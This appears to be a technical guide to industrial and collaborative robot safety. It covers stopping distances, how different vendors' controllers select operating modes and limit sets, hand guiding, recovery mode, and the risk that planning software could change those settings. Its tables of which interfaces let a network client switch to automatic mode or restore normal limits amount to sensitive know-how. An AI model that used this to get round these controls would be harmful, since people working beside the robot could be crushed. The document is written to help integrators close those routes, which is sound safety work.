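The example understates the difference between the two speeds because it uses the same stopping time for both. An arm that can stop from 2,000 mm/s in 0.3 s could, with the same deceleration, stop from 250 mm/s in about 0.04 s, so it would travel roughly 155 mm instead of 188 mm. According to DGUV, braking distance depends on load, speed and how far the arm is extended. If power is cut immediately, it also depends on the temperature, wear and dirt of the brakes. DGUV describes the manufacturer's stopping figures as standard values that need validation under real conditions, so an integrator should measure the stopping performance of the actual robot with its actual tool.

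Even 188 mm is too far if the technician's hand is 100 mm from a clamp. DGUV considers bumping generally the only hazard at 250 mm/s, but wants a lower speed where the robot could crush or shear something. The limit also applies to the tool holder, and the tip of a long tool can move faster than the holder when the wrist turns.

The formula assumes that releasing the switch starts the braking, which is true in T1 and T2. If the robot had changed to automatic mode without the technician noticing, the arm would keep moving after they released the switch. They would then have to find the emergency stop, and at 2,000 mm/s the arm would travel another two metres for each second that took.

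### What the model leaves out

The model treats failures as independent. On an older robot, the same ordinary software may process the hold-to-run signal and enforce the 250 mm/s limit. A single error could then start the arm and let it run too fast, so the technician would face the 1,500 mm case even though the robot was still in T1. *Safe Working Procedures* warns against changing the arm's stored mechanical data from the pendant or a PC, because this affects the reduced-speed function. A planner does not need to write such data and should not have permission to. Safety-rated speed monitoring, which KEBA expects on new Class II robots, removes much of this problem.

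Stopping is also less certain than in the model. DGUV's *Industrial robots* warns that the drive electronics that brake the arm in a category 1 stop could fail during the stop, and the arm might then coast or even accelerate. DGUV thinks this is unlikely but recommends that an enabling switch either cut the power at once or trigger a stop in which the controller monitors the deceleration. KUKA warns that even without power, the arm can sag if a brake is defective or the load is too heavy.

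The list of modes is incomplete. DGUV describes robots that recondition valuable parts by plasma welding, a process that somebody has to watch at close range from time to time. Nobody can hold an enabling switch for that long, so the cell needs an additional mode with its own protective measures. KUKA also has a mode for moving the arm after it has violated certain safety limits. The 250 mm/s limit may not apply in hand guiding, where a person moves the arm by pushing it, as Doosan Robotics' *Manual Mode* states for its own arms. On collaborative robots, switching between stored sets of limits can reduce protection without changing the operating mode.

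The model also represents "a person inside" as one person with one switch. DGUV makes the same assumption about the protective measures in T1. A colleague without a switch cannot stop the arm by releasing one, so their safety depends on how quickly the technician sees the arm moving towards them.

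## How the operating mode is set on real controllers

A planner can cause one of these mode changes only if the controller accepts mode requests from something the planner can reach. On some robots, a person has to turn a key. Others need only a tap on the pendant, and a few accept a network message or a value that an ordinary program writes. The same arm may take its mode from the network in one factory and from a key switch in another, depending on how the integrator set it up.

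### How a hardware selector works

A typical hardware selector is a rotary switch with a removable key. The steps below show how a technician might use one to return a robot from T1 to automatic mode. They combine features from several manufacturers, so a particular robot may lack some of them.

1. The technician leaves the cell, closes the gate and puts the key into a selector outside the safeguarded space.
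2. Turning the key switches two separate channels.
3. The channels end at a safety-rated input, where the controller compares them. If they disagree for longer than a short tolerance, it treats the selector as faulty.
4. If they agree, the controller stops the robot and applies the protections of the new mode.
5. The technician resets the gate and then starts the program with a separate control.
6. The technician takes the key away, so that nobody else can turn the selector.

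With only one channel, the controller could not distinguish a broken wire or a sticking contact from a turn of the key. Universal Robots' *PolyScope X* specifies a key switch with redundant wiring, or signals from a dedicated safety PLC, an industrial computer that its maker has designed and assessed for safety functions. When the controller compares the two channels, it must allow some tolerance because two contacts never switch at the same moment. For the two channels of an enabling device, Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* gives a tolerance of one second. The company also requires a mode switch on any robot that uses an enabling device.

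Omron's i4 robots have a key switch on the front panel. According to the *Operation* chapter of their manual, changing the mode automatically switches off the high power that drives the motors. Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment, says that turning a selector must not by itself start the machine. It also says that the Machinery Directive and most standards are unclear on whether the selector's signal needs a safe evaluation, although some product-specific standards are clear. This may be one reason the designs vary so much.

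The removable key lets the technician keep the mode from being changed while working inside. Omron sells a selector that uses the same key as the guard door lock, so the technician has to take the key out of the selector to open the door. Nobody can use that key to turn the selector while it is in the door. Omron says this also prevents people from forgetting to remove the key. The arrangement only works if there is no second key nearby.

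A planner cannot turn a key, but it could still affect the mode if ordinary software handled the signal between the switch and the robot. The safety-rated input in step 3 therefore matters as much as the key.

### Universal Robots' network command and external selector

Universal Robots' arms accept a change of operating mode from the pendant, where a password protects the choice, or from a network command sent to the Dashboard Server. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* says the command is for devices such as key-card readers. A worker holds a card to the reader, which then sends the mode to the robot. Universal Robots warns that the reader should be close to the robot, where the person changing the mode can probably see the cell. The robot cannot enforce this, so the integrator has to. The command contains only the desired mode, so a planner's command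 would look the same as a card reader's.

The command also works when the robot is not in remote control. The functions that start programs, switch on the arm and release its brakes work only in remote control, but Universal Robots lists no such restriction for the mode command. An integrator therefore cannot rely on local control to keep the mode unchanged.

Once a device has used the command, the pendant cannot change the mode and the password has no effect until another command returns control to the pendant. This makes sense with a card reader because it stops people from bypassing the reader. But if a planner sent the command by mistake, a technician could not use the pendant to switch the robot back to manual mode.

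When remote control is on, the same interface can also load and start a program. It can unlock a protective stop, which Universal Robots lists separately from the safeguard stop that an external safety device causes. The company tells users to inspect the cause before unlocking a protective stop, but a planner may be unable to do this. A single network client could therefore carry out most of the steps between manual mode and motion at working speed. An open gate would still hold the arm if the integrator had connected it to a safeguard input.

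An external selector blocks this route, because Universal Robots gives it precedence over the pendant and the Dashboard Server. The integrator connects the selector, assigns it to the operating mode in the safety settings, restarts the robot and confirms the new safety configuration. Anyone who then tries to change the mode on the pendant sees a message that this is not possible. Universal Robots' *PolyScope 5* describes the same choice between a key switch and a safety PLC for another generation of the pendant software. A password protects the safety settings, but Universal Robots publishes the default, so the integrator should replace it.

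### What a lost signal selects

According to Universal Robots, a low signal at the mode input of its arms selects automatic mode and a high signal selects manual mode. The signal also goes low when a wire breaks or the selector loses power. Safety engineers usually design signals so that losing one leads to the safer state. For example, a gate switch sends a signal while the gate is closed, so a broken wire has the same effect as an open gate. If a technician is in the cell, losing the mode signal leads to the less safe state, because it selects automatic mode, in which the enabling device has no effect.

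Two channels solve part of this problem. Suppose both channels are high in manual mode and low in automatic mode. If one wire breaks in manual mode, the channels differ and the controller can detect the fault. But if a shared plug comes loose, both channels go low together, and the controller receives the same signals as when a person selects automatic mode.

Some mode selection systems avoid this by using a separate signal for each mode. *Operating Instructions Electronic-Key-System EKS2* (2021), from the German safety switch maker EUCHNER, describes a device with six safety outputs, of which exactly one must be on to indicate a mode. A fault that changes one output therefore leaves either none or two on, and neither state is valid.

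| Fault while the robot is in manual mode | Two channels, both low for automatic | One signal for each mode |
|---|---|---|
| One wire breaks | Channels disagree, so the controller can detect it | No signal, so the controller can detect it |
| All wires lose power | Looks like automatic mode | No signal, so the controller can detect it |
| A false signal appears for another mode | Needs both channels to fail in the same way | Two signals, so the controller can detect it |

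During a normal mode change, the old signal must turn off before the new one turns on. EUCHNER allows a gap of 2 to 60 milliseconds and treats anything longer as a fault, which leads to the safe state. Schneider Electric, a French automation company, offers a ready-made program block for safety PLCs that follows similar rules. The block gives an error immediately if two mode signals are on at once, and after a set time if none is on.

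Schneider Electric's block also has a separate input that locks the current mode, for example with a key switch. While the lock is on, the block does not evaluate the mode signals, so a stray signal cannot change the mode. However, a faulty selector could go unnoticed until somebody unlocks the mode.

An integrator who uses a safety PLC with a Universal Robots arm could have the PLC read one signal for each mode and trigger a safeguard stop whenever the combination of signals is invalid. An integrator who uses a simple key switch can at least test the setup by disconnecting the switch while nobody is in the cell. The robot should stop and stay stopped until a person has dealt with the fault.

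### FANUC's external mode selection

FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, sells an option that lets an external safety system set the robot's operating mode. According to FANUC America's *External Mode Select*, the external system chooses between automatic mode, T1 and T2 through safety-rated inputs, which replace the switch on the operator panel. The company says the option is certified to Category 4, PL e and SIL 3. Category 4 is a redundant structure that keeps its protection even if undetected faults accumulate, and SIL 3 is the highest grade for machinery in a parallel system of safety ratings.

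These grades are higher than the PL d that robots usually need, but they describe only how reliably the controller receives and applies the mode signal, not why the signal was sent. If a safety PLC sends automatic mode only when somebody turns a key beside the cell, a planner cannot influence the mode. But if the PLC's program copies a request from an ordinary production computer that a planner can write to, the robot can receive a valid PL e signal for a mode change that no person chose.

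FANUC America says the option suits lines where people have limited access to the controller, and remote and unmanned operation. It claims that central mode control reduces human error but gives no figures. Central control may prevent some mistakes, such as leaving one robot on a line in the wrong mode, but the person or system choosing the mode may be unable to see who is in the cell. An integrator could keep the benefits by programming the safety PLC to release automatic mode only after somebody has checked the cell and pressed a button next to it.

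When a safety PLC acts as the external mode selector for a Universal Robots arm, the PLC's program likewise decides whether a network request can change the mode.

### Modes that ordinary software sets

According to SEW-Eurodrive's *External selector switch for operating modes*, the company's robot controller can take its operating mode from a user interface, a monitoring program or a fieldbus, which is an industrial network that connects controllers with other devices. A planner that could write to the fieldbus could therefore request a mode directly.

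The integrator can connect a key switch instead, and the user program copies the switch's position into a variable. Once the program has selected a mode this way, the controller ignores mode requests from the other three sources. This resembles the precedence rule on Universal Robots' arms, but SEW-Eurodrive includes the words "not safe" in the variable's name. Only ordinary software gives the key precedence over the fieldbus, and any program that can write the variable can set the mode without the key.

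The protection a key switch gives therefore depends on how it is wired. SEW-Eurodrive's *Operator panel* says that the integrator must connect the switch to the robot controller and, if applicable, to the safety controller as well. With both connections, the switch sets the robot's behaviour in the ordinary software and the limits that the safety controller enforces. If a planner changed the mode variable, the robot might try to move as in automatic mode, but the safety controller would still apply the limits for manual mode. If the switch is connected only to the robot controller, it gives no protection against a software error. SEW-Eurodrive's warning about functions without a safety rating applies to this case.

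Doosan Robotics gives software the most direct access to the operating mode. Its *Robot Operation Mode* describes programming interface functions that read the mode and set it to manual or automatic. The company documents the same ability for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source framework for connecting robot software. Neither description mentions a key or confirmation by a person.

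If a program commands more than 250 mm/s in manual mode, the robot may register an overspeed and stop. The arm's light is blue in manual mode and white in automatic mode, which could warn a technician who happens to look at it. Doosan Robotics robots accept motion commands in both modes, so a planner could move the arm in manual mode unless something else, such as an enabling switch, prevents it.

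### Requests that need a confirmation

On other controllers, a request for automatic mode does not take effect immediately. When the key switch on Epson's teach pendant is turned to automatic, the controller's software keeps the robot in teaching mode until it receives a second signal through the connector for its emergency circuits, according to *Operation Mode (TEACH, AUTO, TEST)*, a chapter of the pendant's manual. Changing to automatic mode therefore takes two different actions, while changing to teaching mode takes only one and stops the robot immediately.

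The integrator can mount the switch for the second signal outside the fence, so that a technician who turns the key while standing beside the arm has to leave the cell to complete the mode change. If the integrator connects the second signal to an output that a planner controls, or leaves it permanently on, the key is the only remaining safeguard.

ABB's older IRC5 controllers have a mode switch with a key. *Get Operation Mode*, part of ABB's documentation for its web interface, lists one state for automatic mode and another for a requested change to automatic mode. A person must then acknowledge the request, or software can do so if it is a client with local privileges, according to *Acknowledgement for Operation Mode*. ABB also mentions an option for automatic acknowledgement, which an integrator should leave off if they want a person to confirm each change.

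ABB's newer OmniCore controllers come with a "Keyless Mode Selector", a menu on the pendant. To change to automatic mode, the user selects it and presses an acknowledge button. According to ABB, the motors switch off at every change of mode, and the user must pass through T1 to get from automatic mode to T2.

Unlike other OmniCore robots, YuMi, a small ABB robot for work close to people, needs no acknowledgement for automatic mode, and its motors switch on by themselves after the change. An integrator who lets a planner control a YuMi therefore cannot count on the pause that the other robots provide.

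A mode menu on the pendant can also be used inside the safeguarded space. ABB warns that a user standing there can change the mode and switch on the motors. It therefore requires equipment that blocks automatic operation while anyone is inside, such as an automatic stop connected to the gate. A technician can also lock the mode with a PIN before entering. According to ABB's *Locking and unlocking operating modes*, an operator can set a temporary PIN, but a permanent one requires a special user right. ABB's *Lock operation mode selection* describes how software with suitable rights can lock or unlock the mode, so a planner's account should not have those rights.

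A thread on ABB's user forum, *Controller switches to automatic mode*, describes software that may have changed the mode unintentionally. A user had built a small pendant app that changed the value of a program variable, and reported that the controller switched from manual to automatic mode whenever the app did this. The first person to reply could not reproduce the fault, but the user then reproduced it with a simpler app and posted the event log. The log showed a request for automatic mode, then the motors switching off, then a confirmation.

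The thread ends without an explanation, and one unresolved report is weak evidence of a general fault. The motors were off, so the log does not show a dangerous movement. But if the report is accurate, the controller recorded a confirmation that the user does not describe giving. The app may have run on the pendant, leading the controller to accept it as a local client. If so, the app's local status would show where it was running, but not whether a person had acted.

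The safety-rated part of an OmniCore controller uses the operating mode to choose which functions to run. According to ABB's *Application manual Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), switching to manual mode activates supervision that keeps the tool, wrist and elbow at or below 250 mm/s. It also turns off any supervision of tool speed and tool force that an integrator has set up for automatic mode. If an integrator excludes the robot from the safety configuration, which ABB permits in some cases, manual mode has no safety-rated speed supervision.

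A restart can also determine the mode. ABB's *Product manual OmniCore E10* (2025) includes a controller label that describes the robot as "delivered to start in automatic mode". ABB wants everyone outside the safeguarded space, wherever possible, when somebody switches on or restarts the controller. A planner's account should not have permission to restart a controller while a technician may be inside that space.

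KUKA's documents classify mode selection differently from one controller to another. *KR C4 compact* (2014) lists it in the chapter on safety functions, and *KR C4 compact* (2018) places it directly after the safety controller. The 2015 manual for the Sunrise Cabinet lists it under "Non-safety-oriented functions". The Sunrise controller may still apply the mode just as reliably, because KAN's distinction between selecting and activating a mode would allow ordinary software to handle the choice while the safety-rated part applied the protections. These headings do not show whether a network client could make the choice, so an integrator would have to establish that for the particular controller.

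### Other settings called modes

Robot software uses the word "mode" for several settings that are unrelated to fences or enabling devices. A developer who confuses these settings with the operating mode could give a planner a permission it should not have, or assume there is a lock when there isn't one.

Operating mode is most often confused with the arm's power state. On Universal Robots' arms, "robot mode" describes whether the arm is off, powered with its brakes on, or ready to move. The company's ROS driver, which connects the arm to ROS, has a function for setting this state. According to ROS's *Robot state helper*, the function can switch on the arm, release the brakes and restart a program, and by default the driver starts the helper that provides it. The function does not choose between manual and automatic mode, despite having "set mode" in its name.

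The remote control setting, which determines whether outside devices may operate the robot, is also separate from the operating mode, which determines which protections apply. FANUC's operator's manual *R-30iB, R-30iB Mate, R-30iB Plus, R-30iB Mate Plus, R-30iB Compact Plus* lists the choice of automatic mode, T1 or T2 separately from the choice of remote or local control. Putting a robot into local control may stop a planner from starting programs, but it does not necessarily stop a network client from changing the operating mode, as the Universal Robots command shows.

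A planner needs to read the operating mode correctly even if it can never set it. The OPC Foundation's OPC UA standard includes the value "other" for times when no valid mode exists, such as during start-up or after a failure in the safety system. Universal Robots' interface returns "none" if nobody has set a password for the modes. Software that treated every value except "manual" as automatic would misread both values. It is safer for the planner to send motion commands only when the controller explicitly reports automatic mode.

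### Keys and electronic selection

European law allows other means of selecting the mode instead of a lockable selector, and several companies now sell electronic ones. These address weaknesses of mechanical keys.

Anyone who holds the key can change the mode. Omron's argument for using one key for both the selector and the door assumes that people forget to take keys out of selectors. Duplicate keys are also easy to find for some equipment. ABB's *Product manual* (2017) for an IRC5 controller says that the standard mode key fits every IRC5 controller, and it makes the robot's owner responsible for keeping keys away from unauthorized people. In a factory with twenty such robots, if a technician takes one key into the cell, a colleague can still turn the selector with another. A mechanical key also leaves no record of who used it.

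An electronic key identifies its user. EUCHNER (2025) says that a company can block a lost key and store proof of training on each key, so that only a trained person can select a dangerous mode. EUCHNER sells these systems, so it has an interest in making mechanical keys look outdated, but a mechanical key plainly cannot do either. Pilz's *Operating mode selection and access permission system PITmode* describes a similar product, in which a reader identifies the user and a separate safety-rated unit switches between up to five modes.

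A mechanical key has the advantage that somebody has to turn it by hand. It is also easier to assess. According to *Machine protection*, a trade article in Computer & Automation, a key switch needs only one or two switching elements. An electronic system has more elements, and some of them may be ordinary software. In EUCHNER's EKS2, a reader checks the user's card, a touch panel displays the permitted modes, the user taps one, and the device sends the choice to the safety controller. The device connects to the panel by USB. In an application EUCHNER describes for another of its systems, an ordinary PLC and a fail-safe PLC share part of their memory, and the user selects the mode on the normal operating screen.

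EUCHNER's *Future-proof operating mode selection with the EKS2 and a touch panel* (2024) rates the touch-panel arrangement PL e. This is good evidence that a fault is unlikely to select the wrong mode, but weaker evidence that software couldn't select a mode by sending a valid request. An integrator should ask the manufacturer whether a program running on the panel could send the same request as a person touching the screen.

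Even then, the system would need a valid card in the reader. A planner has no card, so the risk comes from one that somebody has left there. Leaving a card in the reader could matter more than leaving a mechanical key in its lock. Somebody still has to turn the mechanical key by hand, but with the card, the remaining step may be a tap on a screen, which software might be able to imitate.

When the user removes the key, a mechanical selector stays locked in its position, but EUCHNER says that a machine with its electronic system must return to a safe operating mode. Which mode is safe depends on where people are standing, so the integrator's best choice may be to stop the robot and wait for a new selection.

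For a robot that takes commands from a planner, the strongest arrangement seems to be an electronic key combined with physical buttons that connect directly to safety-rated equipment. The key records who changed the mode, and a person has to press the buttons by hand. EUCHNER lists mode selection by pushbutton for all three systems it compares, so pushbutton selection does not require a special design. A mechanical key outside the fence is a reasonable alternative if the factory controls copies of the key.

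### Which products let a planner change the mode

The table compares the products by the interfaces their manufacturers document. It does not cover software flaws or deliberate attacks.

| Product | What sets the mode | Safety rating of the selection | Could a planner on the network change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots, no external selector | Pendant or network command | None given for the command | Yes |
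| Universal Robots, external selector | Key switch or safety PLC | Safety input with redundant wiring | No with a key switch; with a PLC, only if its program passes on requests |
| FANUC America, external selection | External safety system | Category 4, PL e, SIL 3 | Only if the external system passes on requests |
| SEW-Eurodrive, no key switch | User interface, monitoring program or fieldbus | Not safety-rated | Yes |
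| SEW-Eurodrive, key switch | Variable that the user program sets from the switch | Variable labelled "not safe"; a connected safety controller reads the switch separately | Not through the fieldbus mode request; possibly by writing the variable |
| Doosan Robotics | Programming interface, among other means | None given | Yes |
| Epson, *Operation Mode (TEACH, AUTO, TEST)* | Key on the pendant and a second signal | Software holds teaching mode; no rating given | No, because somebody has to turn the key |
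| ABB IRC5 | Key switch, then acknowledgement | None given | No, although local software may acknowledge a change |
| ABB OmniCore | Pendant menu, with an optional PIN | None given for the menu | No documented way; one unresolved user report about a pendant app |
| KUKA Sunrise Cabinet | Depends on the controller's configuration | Listed as non-safety-oriented | Unclear |
| Omron i4, *Operation* | Key switch on the front panel | None given | No, because somebody has to turn the key |
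| EUCHNER EKS2 with touch panel | Electronic key and a choice on the panel | PL e | Only with a valid key in the reader and if software can imitate the tap |

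## Collaborative, reduced-limit, hand-guiding and recovery modes

A robot that works beside people without a fence normally runs in automatic mode. The controller can change the protection without changing the operating mode by switching between limit sets, which are stored groups of safety-rated limits on speed, force and position. A planner that could influence which set is active might therefore leave a person less protected.

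Manufacturers sell many of these arms as collaborative robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaces this term with "collaborative application", because safety depends on more than the arm. For example, an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a blade.

### What replaces the fence

Power and force limiting lets the robot touch a person but limits how hard it can hit or squeeze them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. It distinguishes transient contact, in which the struck body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps it. Integrators now have to measure the forces and pressures in the finished application.

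For an impact, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the highest permissible speed as

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the permitted force, and k is the stiffness of the body region, which the formula treats as a spring. The effective masses of the robot and the body region are m_r and m_h. With illustrative values of 150 N for F_max, 25,000 N/m for k, 5 kg for m_r and 40 kg for m_h, the robot may move at up to 0.45 m/s. If it picks up a 3 kg workpiece, its effective mass rises to 8 kg and the permissible speed falls to about 0.37 m/s.

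Speed and separation monitoring avoids contact with a moving robot. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down so that it can always stop before they meet. The same paper gives the maximum speed towards the person, which can be written as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s T_r)² + 2a_s(S − C)) − a_s T_r − v_h

In this formula, S is the distance between the person and the robot, v_h is the person's speed, a_s is the robot's deceleration, and T_r is the reaction time of the sensor and controller. C is an allowance for how far a person can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects them. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the robot brakes at 5 m/s², the reaction time is 0.2 s and the allowance is 0.2 m. The robot may then move at about 1.5 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and at 0.8 m/s when they are 1 m away, and it must be stationary when they are 0.52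 m away.

Some cells use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot's speed rises linearly from zero at the edge of the protective field to the nominal value at the edge of the warning field. A safety assessor can easily follow this rule, and the paper reports that it was sufficient for the cells studied.

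Speed and separation monitoring does not protect a person the sensor misses, whereas force limits still soften the impact. Integrators can combine the two techniques by applying strict force and speed limits only while a person is nearby.

### Normal and reduced limit sets

Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual* (2026) describes such an arrangement for a small arm with a 50 cm reach. The controller stores a normal and a reduced limit set, each with its own values for the arm's speed, force, momentum, power, permitted positions, stopping time and stopping distance. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* says that the arm typically runs at full speed behind guarding with the normal set and works close to people with the reduced set.

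The manual states that "Reduced is not a safety function". Reduced mode only changes the values that the safety functions enforce. The speed limit has performance level PL d in both the normal and reduced sets, so a normal limit of 1,500 mm/s allows the robot to move at that speed even when somebody is standing near it.

A safety-rated input can switch between the sets of limits. A low signal selects the reduced set, so a broken wire has the same effect as detecting a person. This design is better than that of the mode input on the same arms, where a lost signal selects automatic mode.

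The other trigger is a boundary in space, which Universal Robots calls a trigger plane. The reduced set applies while the tool or elbow is beyond the plane, for example above a table where a person hands over parts. A planner can restore the normal set by moving the tool away from the table. This is the intended behavior, but it protects people only while they stay on the reduced side, so somebody who walks around the table meets the robot at its normal limits.

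The plane also depends on the tool data stored in the safety-rated part. The integrator has to enter the tool's position and size, and can define at most two tools. If a planner has the robot pick up a longer tool that nobody has entered, the tool's tip may cross the boundary before the reduced set applies.

On a Universal Robots arm, either the safety input or the tool crossing a trigger plane is enough to select the reduced limit set. A scanner wired to that input therefore keeps the reduced set active while it detects somebody, even if the tool moves back across the plane. Universal Robots documents no command that lets an ordinary program select a limit set. An integrator could give a program that control by wiring an ordinary output to the safety input, or by having a safety PLC copy a request from the network. A planner with access to that output or request could then restore the normal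 set while a person was nearby.

Despite the name "reduced", the controller also does not check that every limit in that set is stricter than in the normal set. Universal Robots requires stricter values for speed and momentum, but does not list force among them. A position boundary that the integrator has assigned only to the normal set stops applying when the controller switches to the reduced set. The integrator therefore has to check each limit in both sets.

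### A person enters and leaves

The following example uses an arrangement that Universal Robots suggests, in which a UR3e works without a fence and a scanner monitors two fields. The outer field selects the reduced set and the inner field triggers a safeguard stop. The switching times come from the manual. The speed limits, 1,500 mm/s in the normal set and 250 mm/s in the reduced set, are assumptions.

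| Event | What the robot does | Could a planner bring the normal set back early? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in either field | Moves at up to 1,500 mm/s | The normal set is already active |
| A person enters the outer field | Slows to within the reduced limits in less than 500 ms; otherwise loses power at once | Only if software can control the safety input |
| The person stays there | Moves at up to 250 mm/s | No; a faster command makes the controller slow or stop the arm |
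| The person enters the inner field | Stops with its motors powered and pauses the program | No, because the outer field still detects the person |
| The person steps back into the outer field | Resumes within the reduced limits, at once or after a reset | No, but the planner's next movement can begin as soon as the stop ends |
| The person leaves the outer field | Returns to the normal set within 500 ms | The planner does not need to; the scanner's signal does it |

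Somebody walking at 1.6 m/s covers 80 cm during the 500 ms delay, so the outer field has to extend at least 80 cm beyond the reach of the arm and its tool, plus a margin for the scanner's own delay. If the field is smaller, the person can reach the robot before the reduced limits are certain to apply.

The normal set could return too early in the last step. A scanner that monitors a horizontal plane might stop detecting somebody who steps behind a fixture or climbs onto a table. The outer field would then appear clear, and a movement the planner had already requested could run at full speed beside that person, even though the planner had not interfered with the safety system.

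Universal Robots warns that standards forbid a safeguard stop from resetting automatically if a person can be exposed to hazards without the safeguard detecting them. An integrator can require a reset button for the safeguard stop, but the robot returns to normal limits when the input signal goes high. To add a confirmation, the integrator could program a safety PLC to keep the signal low until somebody has looked at the whole area and pressed a button. The robot would then work slowly for longer whenever a person walked past, so this makes most sense where the scanner has blind spots.

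### When a learned model detects the person

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) replaces the scanner's distance measurement with a learned model. The authors argue that two-dimensional scanners often restrict the robot more than necessary in tight workspaces and measure less reliably where objects block the view. Their model uses three-dimensional sensor data to predict where a collision could happen. The system then selects nominal speed, reduced speed or a protective stop.

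The learned model may well detect people whom a floor-level scanner would miss. However, it now also controls when the robot returns to nominal speed, so missing a person has the same effect as switching to the normal limit set too early. A low-level controller enforces the chosen speed, and the robot's own collision stop adds a further layer. Unless an assessor has rated both the model and the controller for safety, only the collision stop should count as protection. An integrator could still use the model to slow the robot earlier than the scanner requires, while leaving the return to normal limits to the scanner.

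### Why a programmed speed is not a safety limit

A task program or planner sets a speed for each movement, but even months of low commanded speeds don't limit how fast the robot can move next. Suppose a planner commands 200 mm/s whenever its camera shows a person, while the active safety limit is 1,500 mm/s. If the planner misclassifies a person as a coat on a hook, it may command 1,500 mm/s, and the safety-rated part will allow it.

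The safety module for motor drives in Schneider Electric's *Machine Operating Modes* also does not change the commanded values and intervenes only when the movement exceeds a monitored limit. The active limit set must therefore include 250 mm/s if the robot must not exceed that speed near people.

Even a safety-rated limit has a tolerance. For the UR3e, Universal Robots gives a tolerance of 50 mm/s on the speed limit and 25 N on the force limit. An integrator working close to the permissible contact values should allow for both.

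### Moving the arm by hand

A technician can teach many collaborative robots by pulling the arm into position. Universal Robots calls this Freedrive and provides it for programming in manual mode. The company recommends a limit of 250 mm/s for both the tool and the elbow, unless a risk assessment supports a higher speed. The elbow needs its own limit because it can move quickly in some arm positions even while the tool moves slowly.

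Hand guiding as a collaborative technique, by contrast, is used during production in automatic mode. A worker might guide the robot while it carries the weight of a heavy part. Under the 2011 edition, the guiding equipment had to include an emergency stop and an enabling device, and the robot had to monitor its speed and standstill. Universal Robots says its arms do not provide this form of hand guiding.

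The company plans to add it for the 2025 edition. According to Universal Robots, the new requirements call for a hold-to-run control near the end of the arm, or an enabling device if that is less tiring to hold. Single point of control also applies, so a planner must not be able to start a movement while a worker is guiding the arm.

Existing robots separate manual and automatic modes less strictly. A UR3e also allows Freedrive in automatic mode if no enabling device is configured. Universal Robots says that mixing manual and automatic operation like this is common practice but that the 2025 edition no longer permits it. Integrators should end the practice now on robots that take commands from a planner, because a technician with a hand on the arm may not expect the next movement to come from software.

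### Recovery mode and trapped people

Recovery mode is for an arm that is already outside its limits. When the arm breaks a safety limit, the safety-rated part cuts the power immediately. If a joint stops beyond its permitted range, the active limits would block the movement that brings it back. The controller therefore suspends the limits on joint position, tool position and tool orientation, and applies values that nobody can adjust.

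| Limit in recovery mode on the UR3e | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 250 mm/s |
| Joint speed | 30° per second |
| Force | 100 N |
| Momentum | 10 kg m/s |
| Power | 80 W |

No program can run in recovery mode, so a planner that works through programs cannot move the arm. A person has to move it by hand or with the arrows on the pendant. They need to take care, because a boundary that normally keeps the tool away from head height no longer applies. Once the arm is back within its limits, an integrator should require a person to restart the program, so that the planner does not repeat the movement that caused the violation.

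A robot arm can keep someone trapped after it stops. After stopping at the force limit, a Universal Robots arm backs off slightly, but the ordinary controller does this, and Universal Robots does not count it as part of the safety function. When the arm has no power, people can force its joints to move against the brakes. The company says this takes two or more people when the arm has clamped someone, and in some situations they have to take the arm apart. Someone working alone beside a planner-controlled robot may therefore be unable to free themselves.

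If power is available, a technician can use the Backdrive function. While they hold the enabling device in its middle position and push hard on a joint, the controller releases only that joint's brake.

### Editing the limits

A planner could do more lasting harm by changing the values in a limit set than by switching between sets. The procedure for editing them on the UR3e makes this difficult:

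1. The integrator enters the safety password, which unlocks the settings, and the arm loses power.
2. The integrator changes the values to match the risk assessment.
3. The integrator applies the changes and restarts the safety system.
4. The screen displays the new configuration, and the integrator checks and confirms it.
5. The pendant shows a new checksum of four or eight digits.

The arm cannot move while the values are half changed, and step 4 requires somebody to look at them. Universal Robots wants the operators' instructions to tell people to check the configuration before they work near the robot, for example by its checksum. This helps only if they know the correct checksum, so a label showing it on the control box would be useful. The checksum does not show whether the normal or the reduced set is active, because both belong to the same configuration. An integrator can indicate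 this by connecting a lamp to the safety output that signals the reduced set.

The safety password has the same weakness as an access code for mode selection. A separate administrator password controls network access and opens the controller's operating system. Engineers may need it to transfer files, so a planner's developers may legitimately ask for it. It should differ from the safety password, and the planner's software should store neither. The controller saves the safety settings as part of the robot's installation, a collection of settings that several programs can share, so an integrator should check whether the planner's account can load a different installation.

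Some edits remove a protection completely. Since PolyScope 5.25, an integrator can disable the limit on clamping torque in the wrist joints, for example so that the robot can push harder. The integrator then has to prevent clamping between the wrist, the payload and the lower arm by other means. The checksum would show that the setting had changed, but not whether anyone had taken those measures.

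Software may also propose new settings. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a method that derives them from records of where operators stand and compares them with the old configuration on cost, cycle time and use of space. Such a tool can find fields that are needlessly large. Its proposal should still go through all five steps, and a person should decide whether the smaller field is acceptable.

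### Whether a collaborative robot needs an enabling device

The claim that a collaborative robot needs no enabling device is partly true for robots under the 2011 edition. It can only concern manual mode, because in automatic mode the device has no effect on these arms. Universal Robots says the device was optional for robots with power and force limiting, and it still offers the UR3e with a pendant that lacks one. The reasoning is that a technician does not need a switch to prevent a contact that cannot injure them.

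This holds if the integrator has validated the whole application for contact and the validated limits are active during teaching. A blunt, light gripper at low speed may well meet these conditions.

A different tool can invalidate the argument. Universal Robots says its safety system does not protect or monitor the tool, so a gripper could crush a finger while the arm stayed within every limit. A sharp edge can pierce skin at a force that would be harmless from a flat surface. The workpiece poses the same risks, and its weight increases the energy of an impact. The UR3e can also move its tool at about 3 m/s, more than six times the permissible speed in the earlier example.

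The force limit has exceptions. The arm can exert high forces at low speed when it is almost straight or when the tool moves around close to the base. Universal Robots also requires an enabling device for its larger UR15, UR20 and UR30 arms whenever somebody teaches within reach of the robot.

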